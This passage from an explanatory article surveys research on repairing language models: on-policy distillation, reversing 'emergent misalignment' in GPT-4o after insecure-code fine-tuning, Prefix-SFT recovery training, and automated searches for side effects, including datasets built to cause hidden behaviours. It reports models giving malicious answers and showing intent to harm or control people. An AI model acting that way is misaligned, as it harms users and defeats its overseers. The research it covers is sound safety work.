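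The scores can also show where a mistake began. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher's penalties were highest where the student's reasoning began to go wrong. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed naturally from the preceding text. Similarly, a teacher would probably penalise "320 minutes" but barely penalise "19,200". Such penalties help the student avoid the first error, but they may teach it little about recovering from one.

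### What on-policy distillation costs

Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The smaller model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, with about 77,000 prompts. The company extrapolates that plain cloning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

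On that estimate, distillation used a ninth of the computing if the teacher's example answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if someone had to generate them first. Nobody ran the 2-million-prompt training, so both ratios depend on the trend continuing. The company sells the training service it used in the experiment.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a comparison of on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning reported by the Qwen3 developers. Starting from 55.0% on the same benchmark, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. These figures exclude the compute used to produce the teacher.

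Another experiment shows that counting prompts can be misleading. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 attempts per step. These 5,120 scored attempts brought the student roughly to the teacher's level on AIME 2024. The teacher was the same base model after reinforcement learning, so the student may have had little new to learn beyond a different way of approaching problems.

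On-policy distillation can also restore skills that a model loses during fine-tuning. Fine-tuned robot policies lose skills too. Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant on both internal company documents and ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original assistant as the teacher, on prompts unrelated to the documents. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%. An engineer who keeps a copy of the old model can therefore use it to demonstrate the old skills, even without the data originally used to train them.

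The method also transfers a teacher's habits to its student. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning style with no loss in performance and no reward for correct answers.

### When a better teacher makes the student worse

A teacher with higher test scores isn't always a better source of corrections. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested two teachers on a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. When the teacher was the student's own earlier version, the student fell back almost exactly to its earlier level. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that model had scored slightly higher than the student.

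Li and colleagues argue that this happened because the method copies the teacher's way of reasoning token by token, and both teachers reasoned in the same way. Because the penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, it can remove a good habit that the teacher lacks. They find that distillation works when the two models already reason in similar ways and the teacher has learned something that the student's training didn't include. If their reasoning differs too much, first training the student by plain cloning on the teacher's answers can bring them closer.

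The scores also become less reliable late in long responses, much as a person has trouble labeling a robot's strange states. According to Li and colleagues, instability starts with the later tokens and spreads back towards the earlier ones. It's therefore unclear how well the method would work for tasks as long as the bug fixes above.

### Reversing an unwanted trait

The experiments that used the fewest corrections tried to undo a trait that earlier fine-tuning had created. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with 6,000 coding examples and then fine-tuned the resulting model on good ones.

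Their measure used 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers, counting as misaligned those that showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of answers, a single ambiguous case, still counted as misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% did.

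The paper is inconsistent about the number of examples. Thirty-five steps of four examples each make 140, but the text gives 120, a table gives 200 and the abstract gives "a few hundred". Even 200 is a thirtieth of the number that created the trait.

This result probably depends on what the model had learned before. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to kinds of character, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. If the insecure code mainly made an existing character more active, a few good examples could be enough to switch the model back to its usual character, whereas a robot that has never learned to fold a box would have to be taught from scratch.

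The repair was also less complete on a broader set of tests than on the main score. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another domain mainly stop the trait from spreading, while examples from the original domain do more to reverse its source. They limit their claim to this type of misalignment.

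Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that fine-tuning on good examples can leave a behaviour in place under conditions the examples did not cover.

Every example in the OpenAI study pairs an ordinary prompt with a good answer, so none shows how to recover after a bad beginning. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes Prefix-SFT, a method that supplies such recoveries. It cuts off a misaligned response at a random point and adds a fixed sentence that begins "On reflection, I should not continue down that path," followed by a safe answer. The training loss excludes the misaligned part, as Lauffer and colleagues' loss excluded the student's turns. Using the same sentence for every recovery is convenient, but the model could pick it up as a habit, like the raised arm in Team Friday's takeovers.

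### Side effects of narrow repairs

A repair can change behaviour that nobody thought to test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic search for such changes. The search gives the original and repaired models the same groups of related prompts. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two versions. Another language model then tests this description by using it to identify which version wrote each new answer. A statistical correction limits false discoveries.

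To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The search identified the persona in every run, even though it used only prompts about other traits. They then applied the method to three real changes to models, including broad retraining on another model's reasoning and knowledge editing, which alters chosen facts and is meant to leave everything else unchanged.

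| Prompts | Groups tested | Differences confirmed after broad retraining | Differences confirmed after knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and opinions | 135 | 108 | 41 |
| Prompts that may elicit stereotypes | 50 | 25 | 37 |

So the narrower change had detectable effects on more groups of the second kind than the broad one did. Many of the differences were subtle. On the personality prompts, the confirmed descriptions of the edited model ranked a random pair of answers correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pope and colleagues didn't test corrective demonstrations, but the same search would work for comparing a model before and after a set of corrections.

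Reading the corrections before training on them may not reveal their side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, generated 6,575 datasets that each look like ordinary training data but produce one of eight unexpected behaviours. Leading language models predicted these effects better than people did, so an engineer could ask a model to review her corrections first.

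Some side effects depend on the model's earlier training as well as the new data. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on documents can link two behaviours so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. Someone who doesn't know the earlier training data then has difficulty predicting the effects of fine-tuning, as does the teacher of any black-box learner.

Gentler training doesn't seem to solve this problem. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how far a trait spread beyond the domain of the training data. For each pair of domains, spread increased with the amount learned along roughly the same line across model families, model sizes and common training settings. Changing those settings to limit the spread will therefore usually also limit what the model learns from the examples. The result applies to training that updates every layer of the network.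 It concerns traits that training adds, so it's less certain that repairs spread in the same way.
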